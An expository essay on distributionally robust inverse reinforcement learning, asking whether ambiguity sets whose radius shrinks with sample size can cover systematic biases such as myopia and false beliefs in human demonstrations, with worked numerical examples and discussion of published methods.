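# Whether statistically sized ambiguity sets cover systematic bias in human demonstrations

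## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Given a record of choices, these methods find a reward function, a numerical scoring of what happens, under which those choices make sense. Economists use a closely related idea, revealed preference, to infer shoppers' tastes from their purchases. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to understand animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks whose goals are hard to write down by hand. Researchers have also applied it to language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) learned rewards from 4,000 example answers and used them to train a small model, though the examples came from another language model, GPT-5.1, rather than from people.

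People put things off and misjudge odds, and a method that takes their choices at face value can mistake these errors for preferences. Distributionally robust inverse reinforcement learning treats the observed behaviour as only one of many possible patterns, collects the patterns close to it into an ambiguity set, and picks the answer with the best worst-case result across the set. The set often shrinks as more choices are recorded. This makes sense if the problem is too little data, but it is less clear how it helps when a person makes the same mistake every day.

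### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of someone acting step by step in a world that responds. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before. The model represents behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state.

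The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each step from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the price of delay: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. In the formal version that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, the worth of a path through the process is

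$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

and an optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible. Small differences in $\gamma$ compound. At 0.95 a reward five steps away keeps roughly three quarters of its value, and at 0.90 roughly three fifths.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed, optimal behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell posed this problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal because every policy earns the same reward. The feasible reward set consists of all reward functions compatible with the observed behaviour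 under the stated assumptions. Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour can leave many reward functions in this set.

### What the learner has to assume about the person

The phrase "under the stated assumptions" carries a lot of weight in that definition. Behaviour alone implies no reward function at all. The learner, meaning the algorithm that does the inferring, also needs a behavioural model: an assumption about how a demonstrator with a given reward function acts. (The demonstrator is the person, or agent, whose behaviour the learner observes.)

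The simplest behavioural model is that the demonstrator is optimal. It is brittle, because a single slip contradicts it, so many methods leave room for noise. The usual choice is to treat the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational: better actions get exponentially higher probability, but the best one does not always win. In symbols,

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^\star(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^\star(s,a')\big)},$$

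where $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach the optimal ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe this noisy rationality as the typical model in research on inferring rewards. There is a second assumption tucked inside $Q^\star$, which *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) spells out: the person plans with the true dynamics of the task, so the person's idea of what leads to what is correct.

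The preferences a learner infers from the same behaviour depend on its model of how people act. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone walking through a simple grid of streets to find a place to eat. The walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café, although a shorter one passes a doughnut shop. A learner that allows only for random noise has to attribute the detour to a lot of noise, whereas one that allows for temptation can conclude that the walker wants the café and is avoiding the doughnuts. If there is also a noodle shop that is closed, a learner that allows for ignorance can conclude that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

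Researchers cannot simply find the right model. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They conclude that the behavioural model will always contain some error.

### Ambiguity sets and the worst case

The hedging machinery comes from distributionally robust optimization, a field with roots in operations research, statistics and control theory, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey. Suppose the learner has counted how often the person chose each option. Those frequencies form the observed distribution, $\hat P$. Instead of trusting it exactly, the learner draws a ball around it:

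$$\mathcal{P}=\{\,Q: D(Q,\hat P)\le r\,\}.$$

This ball is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions over behaviour that the method treats as possible and guards against. $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions, and the radius $r$ is the largest distance at which a distribution still belongs to the set. The learner then solves a min-max problem,

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x,Z)\big].$$

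Here $x$ is whatever the learner has to choose, either a reward function or a policy. $Z$ is a piece of behaviour drawn from $Q$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $x$ does on $Z$. Working from the inside of the formula outward, the learner finds the distribution in the set under which each candidate $x$ does worst, then chooses the candidate whose worst case is least bad.

Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, applied this scheme to inferring preferences. One of their losses measures how much worse a person's actual decision is than the best available one, judged by the candidate objective. In a recent descendant of this work, *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) observe a group of drones by radar and estimate each drone's utility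 function by minimising the worst-case estimation error over an ambiguity set centred on the observations.

The larger the radius, the less the data influence the learner. At $r=0$, the set contains only the observed distribution, and the learner treats it as exact. As the radius grows without limit, the data stop mattering. Kuhn and colleagues report an example from portfolio selection, where the best robust plan in that limit is to split the money equally among all available assets, whatever their past returns.

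Two distances will be needed. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{B}\,|P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the outcomes themselves are. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan says how much sand to move from each place to each other place in order to turn one pile into the other, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, when moving a unit of sand costs as much as the distance it travels:

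$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\kappa}\big[d(X,Y)\big],$$

where $\kappa$ ranges over the joint distributions of $X$ and $Y$ that have $P$ and $Q$ as their separate distributions. (A general version raises $d$ to a power $p$ and takes the $p$-th root at the end.) Take one commuter who always leaves home at 8:00 and another who always leaves at 8:01. The total variation distance between their departure times is 1, the maximum, because the two never leave at the same minute. The Wasserstein distance is one minute. When there are only two options, and the learner sets the distance between them to 1, the two measures agree: both equal the difference in how often the person picks a given option.

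Many methods take the radius from a concentration bound, a theorem that limits how much the frequencies in a sample of a given size are likely to differ from the long-run frequencies. This statistical radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate. It is meant to provide coverage, which means that, with a stated confidence such as 95%, the ambiguity set contains the distribution that generated the data.

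### Sampling error and systematic bias

A learner's estimate of someone's behaviour can be off because the record is short, just as a fair coin can easily land heads seven times in ten tosses. This is sampling error, the gap between the frequencies in a finite record and the long-run frequencies of the process that produced it. The randomness of a Boltzmann-rational person produces this kind of error, which averages out as the record grows. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) puts a confidence region around the inferred reward rather than the behaviour, and the region's squared radius falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations collected in each round.

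Systematic bias is a departure from the behavioural model that recurs in the same direction, so it does not average out. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who had watched this person for ten years would predict very well whether they will smoke tomorrow, but could still get their values wrong. Villin and colleagues prove guarantees that assume the demonstrator is optimal at a known level of noise. When the demonstrator departs from that assumption, the guarantees hold only with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

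Not every human mistake is a bias in this sense. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) note that much earlier work studied demonstrators who were still exploring or learning a task, whose mistakes fade as observation continues. They contrast these mistakes with a cognitive bias such as confirmation bias, which filters what a person takes in and so leaves them settled on a distorted belief.

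The rest of this discussion focuses mainly on two biases, myopia and false beliefs. Myopia means acting on too low a discount factor. False beliefs here means acting on wrong transition probabilities, like the walker who thinks the noodle shop is open. Hong and colleagues model both as competent planning in the wrong decision process, so the person does the same calculation as an unbiased planner with one input changed. This is convenient because the size of the bias becomes the size of the change in $\gamma$ or in the probabilities. But it simplifies real impatience, which often looks hyperbolic. People take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, a reversal that no constant discount factor can produce.

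The unbiased counterpart of a person's behaviour is what the same person, with the same reward function, would do without the bias. Nobody observes this counterpart, and defining it requires a judgement about what counts as a mistake. A low discount factor, for example, could be a bias or could reflect how much the person cares about the future. The example below settles this question by stipulation.

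### One unit now or more later

A person repeatedly chooses between 1 unit of reward now and $\theta$ units five steps later, and the choices are independent. The learner estimates $\theta$, which measures how much the person values the later reward and has a true value of 2. The person is Boltzmann-rational with inverse temperature 2 and uses a discount factor of 0.90 per step. The learner assumes 0.95, which is correct by stipulation, so the person is myopic.

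With two options the Boltzmann formula reduces to a single curve in the difference between their values:

$$P(\text{later})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2\,(\gamma^5\theta-1)\big)}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.90, the later reward feels worth $2\times0.90^5=1.181$, slightly more than the 1 unit available now, and the person chooses it 59.0% of the time. At 0.95, it would feel worth $2\times0.95^5=1.548$, and the same person without the bias would choose it 74.9% of the time. The difference is 16.0 percentage points, calculated from the unrounded values. This is also the total variation distance between the two behaviours, and it equals the Wasserstein distance because the options are one unit apart.

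Sampling error in this example shrinks as more choices are recorded. The observed frequency typically misses the long-run 59.0% by about 5 points after 100 choices and by about half a point after 10,000. The 16.0-point gap does not shrink, because it is the difference between two long-run frequencies and does not depend on the number of choices recorded.

A false belief could produce the same numbers. Suppose the person has the correct discount factor of 0.95 but believes that the later reward arrives only 76.3% of the time, when it always arrives. The later option again feels worth 1.181, and the person again chooses it 59.0% of the time.

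The gap matters because someone may act on the inferred reward, such as an assistant choosing on the person's behalf. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later reward is the better choice whenever $\theta$ exceeds $1/0.95^5=1.292$. The true value of 2 is well above this threshold. But a learner that attributes the 59.0% to someone with a discount factor of 0.95 will underestimate $\theta$, and a stronger bias or a smaller true reward could push the estimate below the threshold.

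An ambiguity set drawn around the observed 59.0% can therefore be meant to contain either the distribution that generated the data, which is the myopic person's long-run behaviour, or the unbiased counterpart at 74.9%. A statistical radius comes with a guarantee for the first. People disagree about whether it also needs to cover the second, and what to do if it cannot. Some hold that a statistical radius suffices because its purpose is to handle limited data. Others object that it leaves bias uncovered, and that collecting more demonstrations only tightens the set around the wrong behaviour. People who accept that criticism have proposed two repairs. One adds a floor, a constant that stays in the radius however much data arrives. The other reshapes the set so that it admits only those departures from the observed behaviour that named biases such as myopia could produce.

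## The case for a radius set by sample size

A commuter who wrongly believes that the motorway is always jammed takes a slower road every morning and will almost certainly take it again tomorrow. A transport planner forecasting traffic needs a model that puts this commuter on the slower road, and correcting the mistaken belief inside the model would make the forecast worse. A learner with this purpose needs an ambiguity set that covers the distribution that generated the data, biases included. Each new observation helps to estimate that distribution, so a radius that shrinks as observations accumulate suits this purpose well.

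Work on distributionally robust optimization usually has the same target. In *Distributionally Robust Learning*, Chen and Paschalidis (2020) describe the ambiguity set as built from the observed samples and known properties of the true data-generating distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues apply the idea to preferences and give the clearest version of the argument, because they explicitly state what they think the learner should predict.

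### Scoring candidates by observed behaviour

In their setting, the demonstrator receives a signal $s$, such as today's prices, and picks a response $x$, such as a basket of goods, from the set $X(s)$ of possible responses. A perfectly rational demonstrator picks the response with the lowest cost $F(s,x)$, where cost is negative reward. The learner knows $X(s)$ but not $F$. It records $N$ signal-response pairs and looks for the candidate cost function $F_\theta$ that explains them best.

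The obvious way to score a candidate would be to compare $F_\theta$ with $F$ directly. The learner never sees $F$, though, and even a perfect record of behaviour would fit many cost functions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore score candidates on behaviour. Their predictability loss is the squared distance between the actual response and the nearest response that the candidate predicts. It comes closest to what the learner wants, but minimising it is NP-hard, so it is practical only for small problems. In its place they propose the suboptimality loss, the extra cost of the actual response under the candidate:

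$$\ell^{\text{sub}}_\theta(s,x)=F_\theta(s,x)-\min_{y\in X(s)}F_\theta(s,y).$$

An older alternative, the first-order loss, uses the slope of the candidate cost at the actual response to measure how much room for improvement remains. For convex, differentiable candidates the three losses stand in a fixed order:

$$\ell^{\text{first}}_\theta\;\ge\;\ell^{\text{sub}}_\theta\;\ge\;\frac{\mu}{2}\,\ell^{\text{pred}}_\theta ,$$

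where $\mu$ measures how sharply the candidate cost curves. A candidate with a small suboptimality loss therefore predicts responses close to the real ones, provided $\mu$ is well above zero. For linear costs $\mu$ is zero and the second inequality promises nothing about prediction.

All three losses compare the candidate with the response the demonstrator gave. None of the formulas includes the response the same person would have given without a bias.

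### The two parts of the radius

Imperfect instruments can make a record of behaviour differ from the behaviour itself. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore use two distributions over signal-response pairs. The recorded pairs come from $P_{\text{in}}$, and the learner wants to do well on $P_{\text{out}}$, which describes the same pairs without measurement noise. They assume that the Wasserstein distance between the two is at most a known constant $\varepsilon_0$. For instance, if noise shifts each recorded pair by at most 0.1 units, $\varepsilon_0$ can be 0.1.

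Their Proposition 4.4 gives a radius large enough to cover $P_{\text{out}}$. It requires independent samples and light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare (formally, $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\|\xi\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a>1$, where $\xi$ is a recorded pair). Any quantity with a fixed upper and lower limit has light tails. Write $\hat P_N$ for the observed distribution of $N$ samples. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

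$$W(P_{\text{out}},\hat P_N)\;\le\;\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_N ,$$

so a ball of radius $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_N$ around the observed distribution contains $P_{\text{out}}$ with that confidence.

The proof takes two steps. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from $P_{\text{out}}$ to $\hat P_N$ directly is never longer than stopping at $P_{\text{in}}$ on the way:

$$W(P_{\text{out}},\hat P_N)\;\le\;W(P_{\text{out}},P_{\text{in}})+W(P_{\text{in}},\hat P_N).$$

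The first distance on the right is at most $\varepsilon_0$ by assumption. The second is pure sampling error, and a concentration bound limits it to $\varepsilon_N$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Adding the two limits gives the result.

If $P_{\text{out}}$ lies in the ball, the chosen candidate's loss on $P_{\text{out}}$ cannot exceed its worst-case loss over the ball. The learner can compute this worst-case loss before seeing any new data, and it is an upper limit on the loss on $P_{\text{out}}$ with the stated confidence.

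As data accumulate, the $\varepsilon_N$ part of the radius shrinks to zero, but $\varepsilon_0$ stays, because taking more readings doesn't correct a miscalibrated instrument. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021) uses a similar split for a moving system whose state is estimated from noisy, partial measurements. Its radius has a nominal part for the limited number of runs and a noise part for the error in estimating each state.

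The proof would work for any gap between two distributions. It supports a purely statistical radius because Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use $\varepsilon_0$ for measurement noise. When the learner records behaviour perfectly, $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the same distribution, $\varepsilon_0$ is zero, and only the shrinking term remains. They also show that, in this case and with a suitable schedule of confidence levels, the learner's answer converges to one that minimises the loss on future behaviour.

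### Predicting people as they are

This treatment of $\varepsilon_0$ follows from the learner's goal, which Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues take to be predicting the demonstrator's responses apart from measurement noise, whether or not those responses are rational. The learner should therefore filter out imperfections caused by a bad sensor but predict those caused by the demonstrator's own limits. They acknowledge that a learner may confuse the two kinds of imperfection because they can look alike in the data.

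A stable bias is then part of the target. The myopic person in the example picks the later reward 59.0% of the time under both $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$, and neither distribution contains the unbiased counterpart's 74.9%. The ball's coverage guarantee therefore holds however myopic the person is.

Coverage of future behaviour has the further advantage of being testable, since a learner can compare its predictions with new choices, whereas nobody observes how the person would have behaved without bias. Aiming to cover future behaviour also spares the learner from deciding which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes. For many uses, predictions are enough. A retailer stocking shelves, for example, needs to know what customers will buy, including what they will regret. A learner that acts on someone's behalf has to do more than predict, and critics of the statistical radius start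 with that case.

Imitation learning, which trains a policy from demonstrations, has a similar goal. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* aims for behaviour nearly as good as the experts' own, and uses a worst-case construction to guard against noise in demonstrations that are not consistently optimal.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues do make room for imperfect people, but in the loss rather than in the radius. Suppose the demonstrator accepts any response whose cost is within $\delta$ of the lowest. Their bounded rationality loss forgives suboptimality up to that amount:

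$$\ell_\theta(\delta;s,x)=\max\Big\{F_\theta(s,x)-\min_{y\in X(s)}F_\theta(s,y)-\delta,\;0\Big\}.$$

A response with an objective value of 3 when the minimum is 2.5 has a suboptimality loss of 0.5. Its bounded rationality loss is 0.1 with $\delta=0.4$ and zero with $\delta=0.5$.

The learner will rarely know $\delta$. If nothing else is wrong with the data or the model, it can estimate $\delta$ and the cost function together, by finding the smallest $\delta$ for which some candidate explains every observed response as within $\delta$ of optimal. This amounts to choosing the candidate under which the demonstrator's worst mistake looks smallest:

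$$\hat\delta=\min_{\theta}\;\max_{i\le N}\;\ell^{\text{sub}}_\theta(s_i,x_i).$$

The procedure can underestimate the demonstrator's mistakes, as the choice between 1 unit now and $\theta$ units in five steps shows. Once the person has chosen each option at least once, the learner can set $\theta$ to 1.292. At a discount factor of 0.95, this makes the two options equally good, so neither choice is a mistake and the estimate of $\delta$ is exactly zero. The learner infers that the person is perfectly rational and indifferent, when the true $\theta$ is 2 and the person is myopic. The formula also ignores how often the person picked each option, because it uses only the largest mistake. Even a correct $\delta$ limits only the size of each mistake and does not capture that all the mistakes favor the present.

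Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues tested both interpretations of imperfect data in simulations with linear costs and ten training samples. They drew each simulated response at random from those whose cost was within 1 unit of the minimum. In the first test, they treated the imperfections as measurement noise and scored the learner on the exact optimal responses. In the second, they treated them as bounded rationality, gave the learner the true $\delta$, and scored it on new imperfect responses. They compared the robust method with one that minimises the average first-order loss without an ambiguity set.

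In the second test, with 50 signal variables and 50 response variables, the robust method had an average suboptimality loss of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the competing method. But the competing method had a slightly lower predictability loss, the measure closest to the stated goal, in almost every configuration. With 50 signal and 20 response variables, for example, its loss was 0.58, compared with 0.60 for the robust method. The margins are small, but this slightly weakens an argument that rests on prediction, since only the robust method was given $\delta$.

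The radius in these tests came from cross-validation rather than Proposition 4.4. The learner sets aside part of the data, fits the rest with radii from 0.0001 to 0.5, and keeps the radius that does best on the part set aside. This procedure has the same target as the statistical radius when the person is biased. The data set aside carry the same bias as the data used for fitting, so the learner chooses a larger radius only when that helps to predict biased behaviour.

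### How slowly the ball shrinks

The size of $\varepsilon_N$ matters for a second defence of the statistical radius, which is that in practice the ball may be wide enough to contain some bias anyway. Let $d$ be the number of variables in a signal-response pair. For the Wasserstein distance used here, $d$ above 2 and a large enough sample, Proposition 4.4 gives

$$\varepsilon_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\alpha)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/d},$$

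where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on the dimension and on how light the tails are. With one variable the exponent is $1/2$. The table shows what these exponents imply.

| Variables per observation | Radius shrinks, with 1,000 times the data, by a factor of | Data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 10 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 2.0 | about 1,000 times as much |
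| 20 | 1.4 | about a million times as much |
| 100 | 1.07 | about $10^{30}$ times as much |

With ten variables, a thousandfold increase in data only halves the radius. This is because samples spread thinly in high dimensions, so a typical point of the true distribution stays far from its nearest sample even in a large dataset. According to the survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), this rate is essentially the best possible for a ball that must contain the data-generating distribution.

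A learner with ten variables and a realistic amount of data therefore works with a wide ball, and the unbiased counterpart may well lie inside it. If so, the performance guarantee also covers the counterpart. If the radius is now twice the distance to the counterpart, the learner would need about a thousand times as much data to shrink the radius to that distance, and the project may end before then.

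Experiments give some support to the idea that a ball can absorb errors it was not designed for. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues simulated a shopper with a square-root utility function and had the learner search only among quadratic ones. Although the records contained no noise, the learner did best with a radius above zero, which they attribute to less overfitting. However, the error came from the learner's restricted choice of utility functions, not from a bias in the shopper, and the result doesn't show what the ball contained.

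The protection also depends on how many variables the learner records, which is unrelated to how biased the person is. The two-option example has only one frequency to estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, gives a 95% radius of $1.36/\sqrt N$, or 13.6 percentage points after 100 choices and 1.4 points after 10,000. A ball centred on the myopic person's 59.0% no longer contains the counterpart's 74.9% after about 72 choices. The slow rates apply to variables that can take any value in a range. With a fixed, finite list of options, which is common in inverse reinforcement learning, the radius can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ however long the list is, although it starts larger for a longer list.

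### Smaller balls with the same guarantee

Statisticians consider the wide ball a defect because it makes decisions overcautious, and they have found ways to shrink it. They start from the fact that covering the data-generating distribution is sufficient for the performance guarantee but not necessary.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, use a weaker criterion for the radius. They call parameter values plausible if those values best fit at least one distribution in the ball. They choose the smallest radius for which the true parameters, those that best fit the data-generating distribution, are plausible with the desired confidence. For a fixed number of variables, this radius typically shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$.

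A simple case shows why such a small ball can be enough. Suppose the learner only needs to estimate the average of a ten-number response. The sample average differs from the true average by an amount of order $N^{-1/2}$. Shifting every recorded response by that difference produces a distribution with the true average, and its Wasserstein distance from the data is the size of the shift, so a ball of that radius contains a distribution that gives the right answer. If the ten numbers vary continuously, the ball will usually not contain the distribution that generated the data, which lies at a distance of order $N^{-1/10}$.

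The result of Blanchet and colleagues holds in the limit of large samples. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a version for any sample size, under conditions on the loss and the data. With a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, the true loss of every candidate is at most its worst-case loss plus a remainder of order $1/N$. The argument uses the fact that a small Wasserstein ball acts like a penalty on steep losses:

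$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_N}[\ell_\theta]+r\cdot V(\ell_\theta),$$

where $V(\ell_\theta)$ measures how fast the loss can change as the data change. The penalty only has to outweigh the sampling error in the average loss, and that error falls as $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. The formula also shows why a statistician would want the radius to go to zero: a radius that stayed fixed would go on penalising steep losses long after sampling error had disappeared.

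These results strengthen the case for a statistical radius as a tool for prediction, but weaken the argument that the ball protects against bias by accident. With a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$, a thousandfold increase in data shrinks the ball about 32-fold rather than 2-fold, even with ten variables. Since the ball no longer has to contain even the biased behaviour, there is little reason to expect it to contain the unbiased counterpart. A radius can't be defended both as small and as large enough to happen to cover some bias.

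More recently, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses data to set the ball, with a predictive model supplying the centre and a second model predicting the radius. The method then calibrates the second model on separate tasks, where the distance from the centre to the data-generating distribution is known or can be approximated. It records how far each predicted radius falls short of that distance and adds a margin large enough to have covered about 95% of those tasks. If a new task resembles the calibration tasks, the ball covers its data-generating distribution with at least 95% probability.

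Guo tested this on 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, using an approximate measure of distance. The calibrated radius averaged 0.138, and the ball contained the data-generating distribution 95.3% of the time. A ball with a fixed radius of 1.119 contained it every time, but the resulting investment decisions were no better. A third method, with a radius of only 0.029, never contained it, yet its decisions were about as good and its upper limit on the loss held in every problem. Any accidental protection against bias would come from the fixed ball's extra width, but that width did not improve the stated objective, so tuning a learner to that objective would give no reason to keep it.

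Even for someone who cares only about prediction, a tight calibrated radius relies on new cases resembling old ones. When Guo deliberately gave the learner a wrong predictive model in a separate experiment, the calibrated ball contained the data-generating distribution in only 19.4% of tasks, compared with 94.7% under familiar conditions. A stable bias does not by itself make new cases differ from old ones, because it is present in both.

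### A test with noisy signals

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, measured how an ambiguity set affects the inferred preferences themselves. They simulated three radar-like sensors that share a power budget and choose their signals to maximise a joint objective. They then estimated each sensor's utility function from five time steps of these signals, with Gaussian noise added to every signal.

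They compared a direct reconstruction with a robust one, which used a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2 throughout. They set this radius by hand and did not derive it from a concentration bound. The ball was centred on a single noisy dataset, so there was no large sample for such a bound to use. The error is the distance between the sets of optimal joint choices that the true and the reconstructed utilities imply. Over 100 simulations, they report:

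| Method | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reconstruction | 0.0627 | 0.9012 |
| Robust reconstruction | 0.0687 | 0.4624 |

The robust method nearly halved the worst-case error but raised the average error by about a tenth. That is a good tradeoff for a learner with five noisy observations per sensor, and it is the kind of protection expected under the statistical view.

However, the errors in this test were random noise in the recordings. The simulated sensors chose optimally at every step, so they had no bias for the ball to cover. The only systematic distortion came from the recording, where Snow and Krishnamurthy raised any signal below 0.01 to that value, which pushes weak signals upward on average. A test of bias would need sensors that err in the same direction at every step, and a score measured against the utilities they would have pursued without that bias.

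## The case that more data leaves bias uncovered

An assistant that moves money between a myopic person's current and savings accounts by copying the choices it predicts also copies the myopia. Critics of the statistical radius, who have uses like this in mind, argue that a ball whose radius shrinks to zero as data accumulates must eventually exclude the unbiased counterpart of the demonstrated behavior.

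### A fixed gap and a shrinking ball

Let $P$ be the person's long-run behaviour, $P^\ast$ the unbiased counterpart, and $\hat P_N$ the observed distribution after $N$ choices. The argument has four premises:

1. To serve the person's preferences, the ambiguity set must contain $P^\ast$, because that is the behaviour from which a learner with no model of the bias would infer the right reward.
2. $P^\ast$ lies at a distance $D>0$ from $P$, and $D$ does not depend on $N$.
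3. As $N$ grows, $\hat P_N$ converges to $P$.
4. The radius $r_N$ shrinks to zero.

It follows that beyond some sample size the ball excludes $P^\ast$. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which also underlies Proposition 4.4:

$$D=d(P,P^\ast)\;\le\;d(P,\hat P_N)+d(\hat P_N,P^\ast).$$

If the ball contains $P^\ast$, the last term is at most $r_N$, so

$$D\;\le\;d(P,\hat P_N)+r_N .$$

Both terms on the right go to zero, the first by the law of large numbers and the second by construction. $D$ does not depend on $N$, so from some $N$ onwards the inequality is false and $P^\ast$ lies outside the ball.

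With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the ball contains the biased behaviour $P$, so $d(P,\hat P_N)\le r_N$. In that case, it can contain the counterpart $P^\ast$ only if $D\le 2r_N$. Once $r_N$ falls below $D/2$, the ball therefore contains $P^\ast$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

The second premise is close to a definition of systematic bias, though it fails for someone who is still learning the task. The first is more open to dispute, but the weaker criterion of Blanchet and colleagues would help a defender little. Under that criterion, the true reward would only have to be the best fit to some behaviour in the ball. As the ball shrinks toward $P$, the rewards that best fit its members normally converge to those that best fit $P$ itself, and the true reward is one of those only if the bias happens not to affect the fit.

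### Losing the counterpart at 73 choices

In the two-option example $D$ is 0.160, the gap between 59.0% and 74.9%. The 95% radius from Hoeffding's inequality is

$$r_N=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2N}} .$$

Suppose for simplicity that the ball is centred exactly on 59.0%. It then contains the counterpart as long as $r_N\ge D$, which rearranges to

$$N\;\le\;\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2D^2}\approx 72.2 .$$

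With 72 demonstrations, the radius is 16.01 percentage points, just above the gap of 15.98, so the set covers the counterpart. With 73, the radius falls to 15.90 and the set no longer covers it.

In practice, the ball is centred on the observed frequency, which varies from sample to sample, so coverage is lost less abruptly. At 73 choices, the ball still contains the counterpart a little under half the time. By 289 choices, the radius is below half of $D$, and the chance is at most 5% by Hoeffding's bound. The actual chance is nearer 0.3% because the bound is conservative.

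The number of choices before the set stops covering the bias is proportional to $1/D^2$, so halving the gap $D$ quadruples it. The table varies the person's discount factor and holds everything else fixed, including the learner's assumption that this factor is 0.95. The last column gives the value of $\theta$ that the learner reaches with unlimited data. The true value is 2.

| Person's discount factor | Picks the later reward | Gap to the counterpart | Set loses the counterpart after about | Learner's $\theta$ in the limit |
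|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 71.8% | 3.1 points | 1,900 choices | 1.90 |
| 0.92 | 65.4% | 9.5 points | 200 choices | 1.70 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 16.0 points | 72 choices | 1.53 |
| 0.85 | 44.4% | 30.5 points | 20 choices | 1.15 |

The set covers the counterparts of mildly biased people the longest, where the error in $\theta$ is smallest. Losing coverage does not always produce a bad decision. The estimates in the first three rows are all above 1.292, the assistant's threshold for waiting for the later reward. The estimate in the last row is below it, so the assistant would take the immediate reward for someone who is better off waiting.

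### Where the estimate settles

The limits in the last column follow from a general result about fitting a wrong model. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives it in a few lines. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter that gives the recorded choices the highest probability. Write $f_\theta$ for the behaviour that the model predicts under $\theta$. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a choice converges to

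$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log f_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P]-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,f_\theta),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,f_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\log\frac{P}{f_\theta}\right].$$

The last quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse $f_\theta$ predicts the choices than their true distribution does. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since $\mathbb{E}_P[\log P]$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, the most likely $\theta$ in the limit is the one with the smallest divergence from the person's actual behaviour. The calculation doesn't use the unbiased counterpart.

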